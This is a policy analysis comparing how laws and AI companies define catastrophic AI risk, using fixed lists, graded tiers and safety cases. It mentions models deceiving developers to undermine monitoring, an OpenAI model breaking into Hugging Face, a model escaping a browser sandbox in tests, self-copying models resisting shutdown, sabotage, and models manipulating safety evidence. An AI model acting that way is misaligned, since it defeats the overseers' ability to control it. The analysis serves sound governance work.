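The American threshold for casualties is far below the 1,000 deaths in the UK's risk register, but the American figures are becoming a convention. Stephen Casper explains in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that he and other researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center adopted them to define a major act of terrorism that AI makes possible.

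The wording also matters in borderline cases. Ten thousand separate frauds of $200,000 each would cost $2 billion, but a court might well not treat them as a single incident. Meta's list explicitly covers fraud on that scale. If a hacker directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the attack has human oversight, so on a literal reading it falls outside California's second category. It could still fall under Meta's list, which includes cyber scenarios where models help human attackers.

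California's law also explicitly excludes risks from information that people could find in a substantially similar form outside an AI model, from lawful activities of the federal government, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The exclusion for public information resembles the idea of uplift, since it leaves out dangers that would exist without the model. However, it applies to each piece of information rather than to the model's help as a whole. A model that gathers a hundred public facts into a workable plan may provide a great deal of uplift, and it is unclear whether the plan would be "substantially similar" to its scattered sources.

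New York copied California's definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 but warned that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments in 2026 brought the act into line with California's law. The definition in the amended text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, covers the same kinds of conduct, with the same thresholds and exclusions. Illinois followed in July with a definition that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "virtually identical".

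Agreement between three states is weaker evidence for the list than it looks, because the later two largely copied the first. The first was itself a product of bargaining. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, changes to the bill narrowed several definitions, added the exemption for public information, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

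A list written into law is harder to change than a company's. Californian officials must recommend updates every year to the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers, but that review does not include the list of catastrophic harms. Changing that list would take another act of the legislature, while Meta can change the outcomes on its list by publishing a new version of its framework with an explanation.

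### What the state lists require

California's law requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for managing the risks on its list. When such a company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. Companies choose their own thresholds and safeguards. A listed risk does not trigger a ban, and the law sets no level of danger at which a developer must stop.

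Some reports go only to the state. Large developers normally send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of the risks from models they use internally. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most such incidents involve actual harm, but one kind does not, and reporting it gives officials a chance to learn of a problem before anyone dies. In this kind, a model deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

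New York will impose nearly the same duties, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for most incident reports. The state's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including when a large developer breaks its own framework. Illinois adds the yearly independent audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* as a significant step beyond the other two states.

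Like the proposed red lines, the state laws don't specify what counts as adequate. An official in California can check whether a developer published a plan and followed it, but has no legal standard for judging the plan's quality.

### From four dangers to three

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) is a set of recommendations to governments, mainly the US federal government, and is separate from the company's own scaling policy. It has four risk categories: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development that could speed up or worsen the other three. Anthropic chose them because the harm would be severe and hard to reverse, and because frontier models could plausibly enable it soon. It expects the list to need adjusting.

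Anthropic recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's but would attach more requirements to the list. Developers would test their models for each of the four risks, publish a report on them at least every six months, and hire an independent evaluator to check their conclusions. Anthropic also sets out ways for a government to block or deter unsafe models. In one version, an agency could act if a company skipped its required reports, or if either the company or its evaluator found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite the safeguards. The remedies range from fines to a ban on deploying further models and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic suggests that the agency might have to go to court for these.

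By October, Anthropic's representatives were showing members of Congress a draft bill, which Politico obtained and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarizes. Under the bill, the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls.

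Automated research is no longer among the grounds for stopping a model, perhaps because it can lead to the other dangers but does not kill people directly. As a result, the government has to wait until one of the other three dangers is imminent.

The bill's procedure is also narrow. An independent evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Department of Commerce. To halt the model, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. No other federal agency could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. Anthropic has an interest in such limits because the government forced it in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

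Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives. According to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), that bill would let the Secretary of Commerce directly suspend a model after making a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". Semafor reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a third bill, which Cruz described as dealing with "biological or nuclear threats". His one-line description may leave things out, but biological weapons are the only danger that appears on all these lists, since nuclear weapons are absent from Anthropic's list and only on Meta's waiting list.

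### "Foreseeable", "material" and "imminent"

The table compares the lists, how they treat likelihood, and what they set in motion.

| List | Named dangers | Size of harm | Test of likelihood | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's framework, version 2 | Cyberattacks and fraud, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control | Large-scale and devastating, with no general figure | Plausible | Tests, then safeguards before release or further development |
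| California's SB 53 | CBRN weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes, evading control | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | Foreseeable and material | A published plan and reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Foreseeable and material | A published plan and reports, with faster notice of incidents |
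| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated research | Significant death, injury or damage, in line with California | Foreseeable and material | A plan, tests, reports and outside evaluation, with options for blocking a model |
| Draft federal bill, October 2026 | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, evading control | Same figures as California | Foreseeable and imminent, for blocking a model | A plan, reports and outside evaluation, with a court order to suspend a model |

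The California and New York laws do not define "foreseeable" or "material." In ordinary legal use, a foreseeable risk is one that a reasonable person could anticipate, and a material risk is one big enough to matter to a decision. Neither word sets a minimum probability. Both exclude far-fetched dangers but leave developers to judge the rest. Because risk combines likelihood with severity, a small chance of an enormous disaster could be material. "Imminent" is a much harder test to meet. It concerns how soon the harm will come, and a judge is unlikely to call a harm imminent without also thinking it probable.

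A developer's best estimate might be that its model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills a million people. Meta's framework would require safeguards if the model were a material factor in the scenario, however rarely anyone attempted such an attack. In California, the developer would have good reason to treat the risk as material and include it in its reports. Under the draft federal bill, a judge would probably refuse to suspend the model, because nothing suggests that an attack is about to happen.

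Lawmakers have a reason to demand more certainty before they stop a product than before they ask for a report. A needless report takes some staff time, but a needless suspension could cost the company a fortune and deprive millions of people of a useful tool. Officials could also abuse a power to shut down any model they called dangerous. But if the law allows a suspension only when harm is imminent, a court order may come too late to prevent irreversible harm, especially from a model whose weights are already public.

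## The case for graded risk tiers

Many measures fall between asking for a report and suspending a model, such as filtering the model's answers, checking who its customers are, or keeping its weights on isolated computers. Supporters of risk tiers want developers to add these measures in steps as models become more dangerous, and to publish the steps in advance.

Supporters of graded tiers mainly argue that safeguards are expensive and interfere with useful work. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely available model to date, with strong protections against cyber misuse. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the limits will also keep some agencies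 and businesses from repairing weaknesses in their own systems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. Imposing the same safeguards on a model that can barely write a working program would make little sense.

A developer also has a limited number of people for this work. With 50 security engineers and ten models, it could assign five to each model, or 40 to the one model that could help somebody make a weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) justifies its levels on the grounds that they reserve the strictest safeguards for the riskiest models and give safer ones more freedom. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise designed its framework to address risks "in proportion to their severity". A supporter of fixed lists could accept most of this, since a weak model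 cannot contribute to any catastrophe on the list. The two sides disagree mainly about models that slightly increase a remote danger, because a tier system may allow them with light safeguards.

Levels that a company sets in advance also give it time to prepare. OpenAI first published its levels in December 2023, well before its models came near them. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two examples of how the levels guided the company. In June 2025, as its models approached the "High" level in biology, OpenAI set out how it was strengthening safeguards, testing and security. In August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. The levels may not fully explain that pause, because a different OpenAI model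 had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, weeks earlier, which gave the company another reason to tighten its security.

Published levels help outsiders too. Once OpenAI announces that a model is Critical, anyone can look up what the company promised to do at that level and check whether it did. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025), a memo based on an expert meeting convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, makes this argument. It adds that defining an "unacceptable" level forces people to decide how much risk they will bear, a decision it says belongs to governments and the public. Shared levels could also help governments add up the risk across the industry. If ten developers each accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe per year, society faces a chance of about 1 in 100 per year.

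### From test results to safeguards

In a tier system, a developer defines risk levels, tests a model, assigns it a level, applies that level's safeguards, and reassesses the model when something changes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is one example.

To define a level, OpenAI starts from a threat scenario and describes the ability that would make it meaningfully more likely. Its staff then run automated tests, each with a score that suggests the model may have reached the level. In biology, the tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the initial idea to its release. Like Meta, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses and has the best tools available, but it treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

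The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, weighs even a high score alongside other evidence and can ask for a closer study, such as an experiment in a real laboratory. Astra, for example, got a perfect score on a test of exploiting known software flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected web browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. OpenAI concluded that the model was Critical.

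Once a model has a level, OpenAI's staff list the ways the harm could occur, match safeguards to each one, and measure how well the safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the risk that remains with the safeguards in place is low enough. The group advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision with oversight from a board committee.

Caputo and colleagues want developers to begin this process before training, with a forecast based on the planned computing power, data and design, so that they can guard the weights of a potentially dangerous model from the start. They recommend further checks during training, after it, and after release. A released model can move up a tier without changing if a skilled criminal group appears or someone discovers a new way around the safeguards. It can also gain abilities when users connect it to better tools.

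Frequent reassessment can make testing less thorough. Anthropic at first planned a full assessment after every three months of improvements to a model. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), this interval pushed its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing, so the company extended it to six months in October 2024.

### Estimates, scenarios and capabilities

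A developer can base its tiers on estimated harm, on scenarios, or on a model's capabilities. Caputo and colleagues recommend estimating harm wherever a developer can do so reasonably, as aviation and nuclear engineers do. They consider cybersecurity a good candidate because specialists have long experience with attacks that don't use AI. Victims also often report incidents, and weak systems will probably be breached before well-defended ones, so small harms should give warning of larger ones.

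A developer can use such estimates to build a risk matrix, which sorts risks by likelihood and severity. In the memo's example, an 85% chance of a relatively insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious harm might both be acceptable. If the chances rose to 95% and 5%, both might be unacceptable.

Some harms do not fit such a matrix. Estimates of how bad a loss of control would be vary enormously, and damage to fundamental rights has no obvious unit of measurement. For these harms, Caputo and colleagues recommend using representative scenarios, with the full scenario marking the top tier and a partial version marking a lower one. For instance, if the top tier were a model that copies itself to outside computers and resists shutdown, a model that copies itself but obeys a shutdown command might belong one tier down.

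They would rely on capabilities only where scenarios cannot be used either, whereas most companies start with capabilities because they are easier to test. A capability test leaves out who will use a model, and it may fail to flag one that is poor at most of a task but excellent at the step that matters. Governments could supply some of the information about users, since they are better placed than an AI company to find out which groups want a weapon and how skilled those groups are.

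Whatever the tiers are based on, measurement errors can put a model in the wrong one. Caputo and colleagues therefore want a safety margin at each boundary, so that a developer has to act before a model reaches the level judged dangerous. The margin should be larger where tests are less accurate and at higher tiers. If a score of 80 is considered dangerous and scores can be off by five points, a developer might act at 75, or at 65 for the top tier.

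The memo also describes two ways to choose safeguards. Under a "risk budget", a developer may use any combination that brings the model down to an acceptable tier. It could skip a filter that costs $500,000 and cuts successful misuse by 10% if checking customers' identities cut misuse more and cost less. Alternatively, a regulator could require particular safeguards at each tier regardless of cost. That may be better while the science is immature, or if regulators do not trust companies to balance cost against risk. Caputo and colleagues add that if attackers can remove or get around the safeguards, an extremely capable model may be unacceptable whatever its developer does. In that case, a tier system can prohibit the model outright, as a red line would.

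### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a High model as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model as one that could open unprecedented routes. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is far above the thresholds in California's law.

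At the High level, OpenAI requires strong security for the model in all three areas. In biology and cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misuse before it releases the model outside the company. A model rated High in cybersecurity also needs protection against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale.

A model rated Critical needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In 2025 the company had not yet specified those safeguards, and it promised to halt further development of any such model until it had.

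Astra was the first test of that promise. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted a large training run on August 28. It declared Astra Critical on September 1 and released it two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the precautions for development, which include stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, monitoring of all its activity, and an alignment test that a model must pass before internal use. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

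When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber help, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor, and other safeguards backed up those refusals. The Critical level clearly affected how OpenAI handled the model, but OpenAI decided what the level required and whether Astra met the requirement.

The levels may soon change. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework as its models approach or cross thresholds that largely date from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

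### Google DeepMind's critical and tracked levels

Google DeepMind identifies the main routes by which a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum abilities a model would need for each. It calls these Critical Capability Levels, and they cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the automation of AI research. The latest version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds Tracked Capability Levels for some abilities that could cause significant but less than severe harm.

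At either kind of level, Google DeepMind assesses the residual risk before it releases the model to the public. At a critical level, it must also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. For automated research, these rules also apply to risky uses inside Google. Unlike OpenAI at its Critical level, Google DeepMind can keep developing a model without first showing that safeguards on its use are sufficient, as long as the weights are secure enough.

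Google DeepMind grades security on a separate scale, taken from RAND, an American research organisation. It recommends RAND's level 2 for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, with extra measures against insiders and well-funded criminals. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for one that can replace any Google team working on AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

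The company explicitly weighs security against innovation. It accepts that government hackers might want to steal a model that excels at cyberattacks, but argues that society could respond with automated defences, so stronger security is probably not worth the harm to innovation. It accepts the heavy burden of level 4 because a thief with a fully automated researcher could quickly reach abilities far beyond those at the other levels.

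These security levels are only recommendations. Google DeepMind may use weaker security if other companies protect similar models less well, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

### Anthropic's safety levels, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first policy sorted both models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. From October 2024, the term covered only safeguards. A capability threshold told Anthropic when to upgrade its protections, and an ASL told it what to upgrade them to. By May 2025 the policy described three levels:

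- ASL-2 was the baseline for all models. Anthropic trained them to avoid harm, looked for misuse automatically, paid outsiders who found ways around its safeguards, and aimed to stop most opportunistic thieves.
- ASL-3 had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the weights from attackers other than governments. It did not have to stop sophisticated insiders.
- ASL-4 would have to stop governments from stealing the weights. Anthropic had not yet specified the rest.

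A threshold could require an upgrade to one kind of protection but not the other. A model able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic would need ASL-3 security, but not ASL-3 safeguards against misuse by customers. Anthropic would instead have to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk that such a model might pursue its own goals.

### A biology model at three companies

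The three systems correspond closely, for example in how they treat biological weapons. The table compares Anthropic's May 2025 policy with the latest published levels at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Developer and level | What the model can do | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Meaningfully help people with a basic technical background create known biological or chemical threats | Strong security, and safeguards against misuse before release |
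| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat from start to finish without human help | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, tracked | Help groups with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks causing significant harm | Safeguards and an assessment of residual risk before release |
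| Google DeepMind, critical | Help the same groups enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | The same, plus a safety case and enhanced level 2 security |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain weapons and use them | ASL-3 safeguards and security |
| Anthropic, CBRN-4 | Substantially help a moderately resourced government programme | Probably ASL-4, with details to follow |

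Suppose a model could guide a biology graduate through making a known pathogen that might kill thousands. OpenAI would rate the model High, and Anthropic would have applied ASL-3. Google DeepMind would also have to consider how much expected harm the model adds. If very few graduates would attempt this, the model might reach only the tracked level. All three companies would require safeguards before a public release.

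The systems would differ in how they treat a model that helps a small team of experts design a new and highly dangerous pathogen. OpenAI would rate the model Critical and halt development until the company had specified adequate safeguards. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the model would reach CBRN-4 only if it could also give substantial help to a government programme. Google DeepMind has no higher level for weapons, so it could continue development with enhanced level 2 security and write a safety case before release.

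OpenAI's levels are easier to compare with the four that METR reproduces from Microsoft's framework. Both companies use "high" for a model that helps someone with some scientific training make a known weapon, and "critical" for one that helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. But Microsoft also rates a model "critical" if it significantly lowers the barriers to making a known weapon for someone with little skill. OpenAI would rate that model "high" unless it could do the whole job by itself. Companies mostly define their tiers differently at present, so tiers make risks comparable only where the definitions match.

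OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. These fixed baselines limit the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned about, because a model can cross a threshold even if it is only slightly more helpful than last year's.

### When a matrix ranks risks backwards

Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst, criticised risk matrices in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He showed that a matrix can give a smaller risk a higher rating than a larger one. Suppose a matrix treats a chance below 10% as low and a chance between 10% and 50% as medium, and treats anything from 100 to 1,000 deaths as medium severity:

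| Risk | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Rating | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11% (medium) | 110 (medium) | Dangerous | 12 |
| B | 9% (low) | 950 (medium) | Acceptable | 86 |

Risk B gets the milder rating although its expected toll is seven times risk A's. A matrix can also put very different risks in the same box. A 49% chance of 990 deaths would share a box with risk A, although its expected toll is 40 times as high.

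Cox found that risk matrices can do worse than random guessing when the more likely harms are less severe. AI risks may well follow this pattern, since fraud is common and engineered pandemics are not. Even the example in the Oxford memo has this problem, because it rates a 1% chance of a serious harm as acceptable and a 95% chance of an insignificant one as unacceptable. If the serious harm is 10,000 times worse, the risk rated acceptable carries about 100 times as much expected harm as the one rated unacceptable.

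A developer with good estimates can avoid these reversals by multiplying likelihood by severity before drawing the tier boundaries. Each tier is then a range of expected harm, which is close to what Caputo and colleagues want when they ask for numbers behind every category. Without good estimates, more precise arithmetic will not help much. If the chance of an attack could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, that uncertainty matters more than the width of the categories.

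Most companies' levels also avoid the problem in Cox's example because they grade a capability instead of multiplying likelihood by severity. But the problem returns when ratings are compared across areas. A High rating in biology need not represent the same danger as a High rating in cybersecurity, so a developer that split its budget evenly between them could be neglecting the larger risk. The ratings are more useful for setting the minimum a developer must do about each danger than for deciding which danger to address first.

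### Do dangerous abilities come in steps?

Anthropic once promised that by the time it developed models at one safety level, it would have defined the tests for the next. It dropped this promise in March 2025 because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might be well past the threshold for helping with biological weapons but far below the one for automating research, so there was no single next level to prepare for. Anthropic instead promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

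Separate levels for each danger solve part of this problem, and all three companies adopted them. But the abilities relevant to a single danger may still improve smoothly. Defenders of tiers can reply that the response has to come in steps even if the abilities don't. A driver's impairment doesn't jump at the legal alcohol limit, but the police need a number to enforce. Similarly, a company has to decide at some point whether to release a model to the public, however gradually its abilities have grown.

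If so, a framework needs about as many tiers as the developer has distinct responses. Recent changes fit this view. OpenAI removed its "low" and "medium" levels in 2025 because they played no part in its operations. Google DeepMind added its tracked levels in 2026 to handle lesser harms with a lighter process.

Two almost identical models can still get very different treatment if they fall on opposite sides of a boundary, and adding a safety margin only moves the boundary. The difference in treatment gives a company a reason to find that its model falls just below the boundary. Caputo and colleagues expect the pressure to cut corners to be greatest for the most advanced models.

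Some boundaries are also hard to define. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research twice between April and July 2026 and acknowledged that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". By then it had stopped specifying lists of controls for future models, an approach it had found "overly rigid", and begun asking what argument would show that a model was safe.

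## Two other answers: combining lists with tiers, and arguing each case

Developers and regulators can combine a fixed list with graded tiers, using the list to decide which dangers a developer must address and the tiers to decide how much it must do about each. Alternatively, they can keep the thresholds but stop prescribing safeguards in advance, and ask developers to argue that their models are safe, as Anthropic has done since early 2026.

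### Guarantees for the worst events, estimates for the rest

Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, want AI developers to combine guarantees against a few unacceptable events with estimates of the probability and severity of other harms, as older industries do. Each method makes up for a weakness in the other. A guarantee against one accident doesn't help an engineer choose between two less critical repairs, and relying on a low estimated probability is dangerous if the estimate is wrong and the harm is irreversible.

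For AI, Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers write scenarios that run from a cause to a harm, assign a likelihood and a severity to the steps, and update them as tests and incidents bring new evidence. Independent experts would audit the work, and a regulator would compare the results with a limit set in advance before certifying a model for release. The researchers leave that limit to policymakers, because no calculation can settle how much risk people should accept.

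As Touzet and colleagues concede, however, guarantees against unacceptable events do not currently exist. A regulator who required them today would have to refuse every frontier model. The combinations of lists and tiers written so far specify which dangers a developer must examine, or where it must stop, but accept weaker evidence than a nuclear inspector would.

### What the EU code fixes and what companies choose

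The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign as a way of complying with the AI Act, combines lists with tiers in the most detail. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission in July 2025, covers severe risks.

Every signatory must assess four risks from each of its most advanced models: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A company cannot skip one even if it considers the danger remote. It must also search for other large-scale risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights.

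At the next stage, the company estimates the probability and severity of harm from each risk and decides whether the risk is acceptable, using tiers it has defined beforehand. If the risk is too high, the company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It must complete the whole process at least once before putting a model on the European market. It also runs lighter tests along the way, for instance each time training has used a certain amount of computing power.

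| Part of the process | What the code fixes | What the company chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Four that every signatory must assess | Any others that its own search turns up |
| Estimates | Probability and severity for each danger | Whether to use numbers, scores or words |
| Tiers | Measurable, with at least one that the model has not reached | How many there are and where the boundaries lie, including a safety margin |
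| Safeguards | An outline for each tier, published or not, in the company's framework | Which safeguards to use |
| Forecast | When a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far | A range of dates or a probability distribution |
| Decision | No release while the company judges a risk unacceptable | The standard of acceptability, with reasons |

Two signatories could therefore examine the same four dangers and treat similar models differently. One company might have put an ability in its top tier, while the other put it in a middle tier with lighter safeguards. Each has to justify its tiers to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, which needs enough expertise to tell a good justification from a bad one. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these rules, but still urged the Commission to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100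 people.

The code's opening principles support both sides of the argument about likelihood. Under the principle of proportionality, a company's effort should match the size of the risk. Under the precautionary principle, a company that lacks the data for a complete assessment should consider where current trends are heading when it looks for risks. Precaution here mainly widens the search for risks, and it does not require a company to prevent an outcome however unlikely it is.

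Still, a list from outside can make a company address dangers that its own framework omits. OpenAI's framework, for example, has no levels for manipulation. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets European and Californian rules, and that document does cover manipulation.

A drawback of a separate document is that a company can answer a regulator's list without changing the framework that guides its own decisions. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its scaling policy. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticised its compliance framework for being weaker than the policy and lacking binding rules on the internal use of models. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

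### A yellow line before the red one

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI combined the two approaches differently in their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* of July 2025. Their red lines mark intolerable levels of danger, and their yellow lines give early warning. Together the lines create three zones:

- In the green zone, a developer can release a model with routine monitoring.
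- In the yellow zone, it needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release.
- In the red zone, it should suspend development, deployment or both.

The red line is thus the top boundary of a small tier system. With only a red line, a developer has no instructions until it reaches the point where it must stop. The yellow line gives it time to prepare.

Shanghai AI Laboratory used the scheme to test leading models in 2025. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. For biological and chemical risks, the testers could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone. With red lines alone, every model would have passed on every danger, and a developer would have had no reason to pay more attention to persuasion than to cyberattacks. Models have improved so much since then that these results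 are a poor guide to current ones.

### From preset safeguards to a strong argument

Anthropic began moving away from preset rules in October 2024. Its first policy had specified details such as how much computing power testers should use to draw out a model's abilities. Anthropic replaced these with more general requirements because new research could make specific methods out of date. It also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and required its staff to make a case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

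Version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, extended this reasoning from tests to safeguards. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, has four thresholds, and each determines what a developer should be able to argue:

| When AI systems can | A developer should make a strong argument that |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the weights |
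| Stand in for the world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit in order to develop a new weapon as destructive as COVID-19 | The same holds for well-funded teams, which probably requires security around RAND's level 4 |
| Plausibly sabotage important work that people rely on them to do | They will not carry out sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe |
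| Fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams | Neither users backed by powerful states nor the company's own staff can use them to cause a catastrophe, and they are unlikely to cause one by themselves |

The policy still lists specific safeguards that a good argument will probably need. For the threat of sabotage, a developer may at first need to show only that its models are too weak to carry it out. As models improve, the developer will have to add some combination of code review, monitoring and evidence that the models do not tend to deceive people. Once AI can automate research, it may also produce much of the evidence about its own safety. Anthropic therefore wants developers to consider whether their models have manipulated that evidence.

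Anthropic's objection to fixed lists of controls applies, for example, to a list written for chatbots. Such a list might require a filter on dangerous answers, which would do little about an agent that works inside the company for days and has access to the code for training its successor. A developer could install every control on the list without addressing this danger, but would have to address it when making an argument about sabotage.

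Anthropic concedes that, with this flexibility, one developer's idea of a good assessment may be very different from another's. It also recommends the strong argument as a standard for the whole industry, but does not commit to meeting that standard in all circumstances. It has dropped its earlier promise to pause regardless of what rivals do.

Anthropic's plans for itself are more specific. It promises to keep or improve its existing ASL-3 protections against known kinds of weapons. For automated research, it plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for problems. If it were about to develop a model past the research threshold and had clear evidence that no competitor was close, it would require itself to make a strong argument and delay its models until it had one.

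### The parts of a safety argument

Someone writing a safety case divides a main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) follows this pattern for misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions. Its main argument has eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that if such misalignment has gone unnoticed, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

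Some of these claims back each other up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance a model has a severe hidden flaw that would cause catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and that safeguards would stop it 60% of the time. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.8%. If the safeguards work only 30% of the time, it rises to 1.4%, which is worse but does not ruin the argument.

Other claims have no such backup. One of the eight is that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that its staff have thought of the important ways things could go wrong. If they have missed one, the 0.8% does not include it. Touzet and colleagues see this as a general limitation of safety cases, which developers write to show that a system is safe, not to map every route to harm and estimate how likely and severe each would be. They want developers to do that analysis first and use the results as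 evidence in the safety case.

An argument can also rest on a mistaken belief about a safeguard. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen a model's conversations for dangerous content. It then judged that the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons had been higher than it had thought. Returning to preset safeguards would not solve this problem, because ASL-3 already included such classifiers. Developers have to keep checking that their safeguards work, whichever method they use.

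### OpenAI adds safety cases to its tiers

OpenAI turned to safety cases after the Hugging Face break-in. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it proposed requiring structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity.

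OpenAI's proposed safety cases would cover how a developer trains a model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the recommended practices include penalising models that cheat, storing records of their actions where nobody can alter them, and tracking how often models recognise that they are in a test. If that rate passes a preset limit, further progress should be blocked. A serious safety alert should pause the run automatically if nobody acknowledges it in time. OpenAI therefore kept some fixed rules within its arguments, so that a persuasive document alone could not keep a run going.

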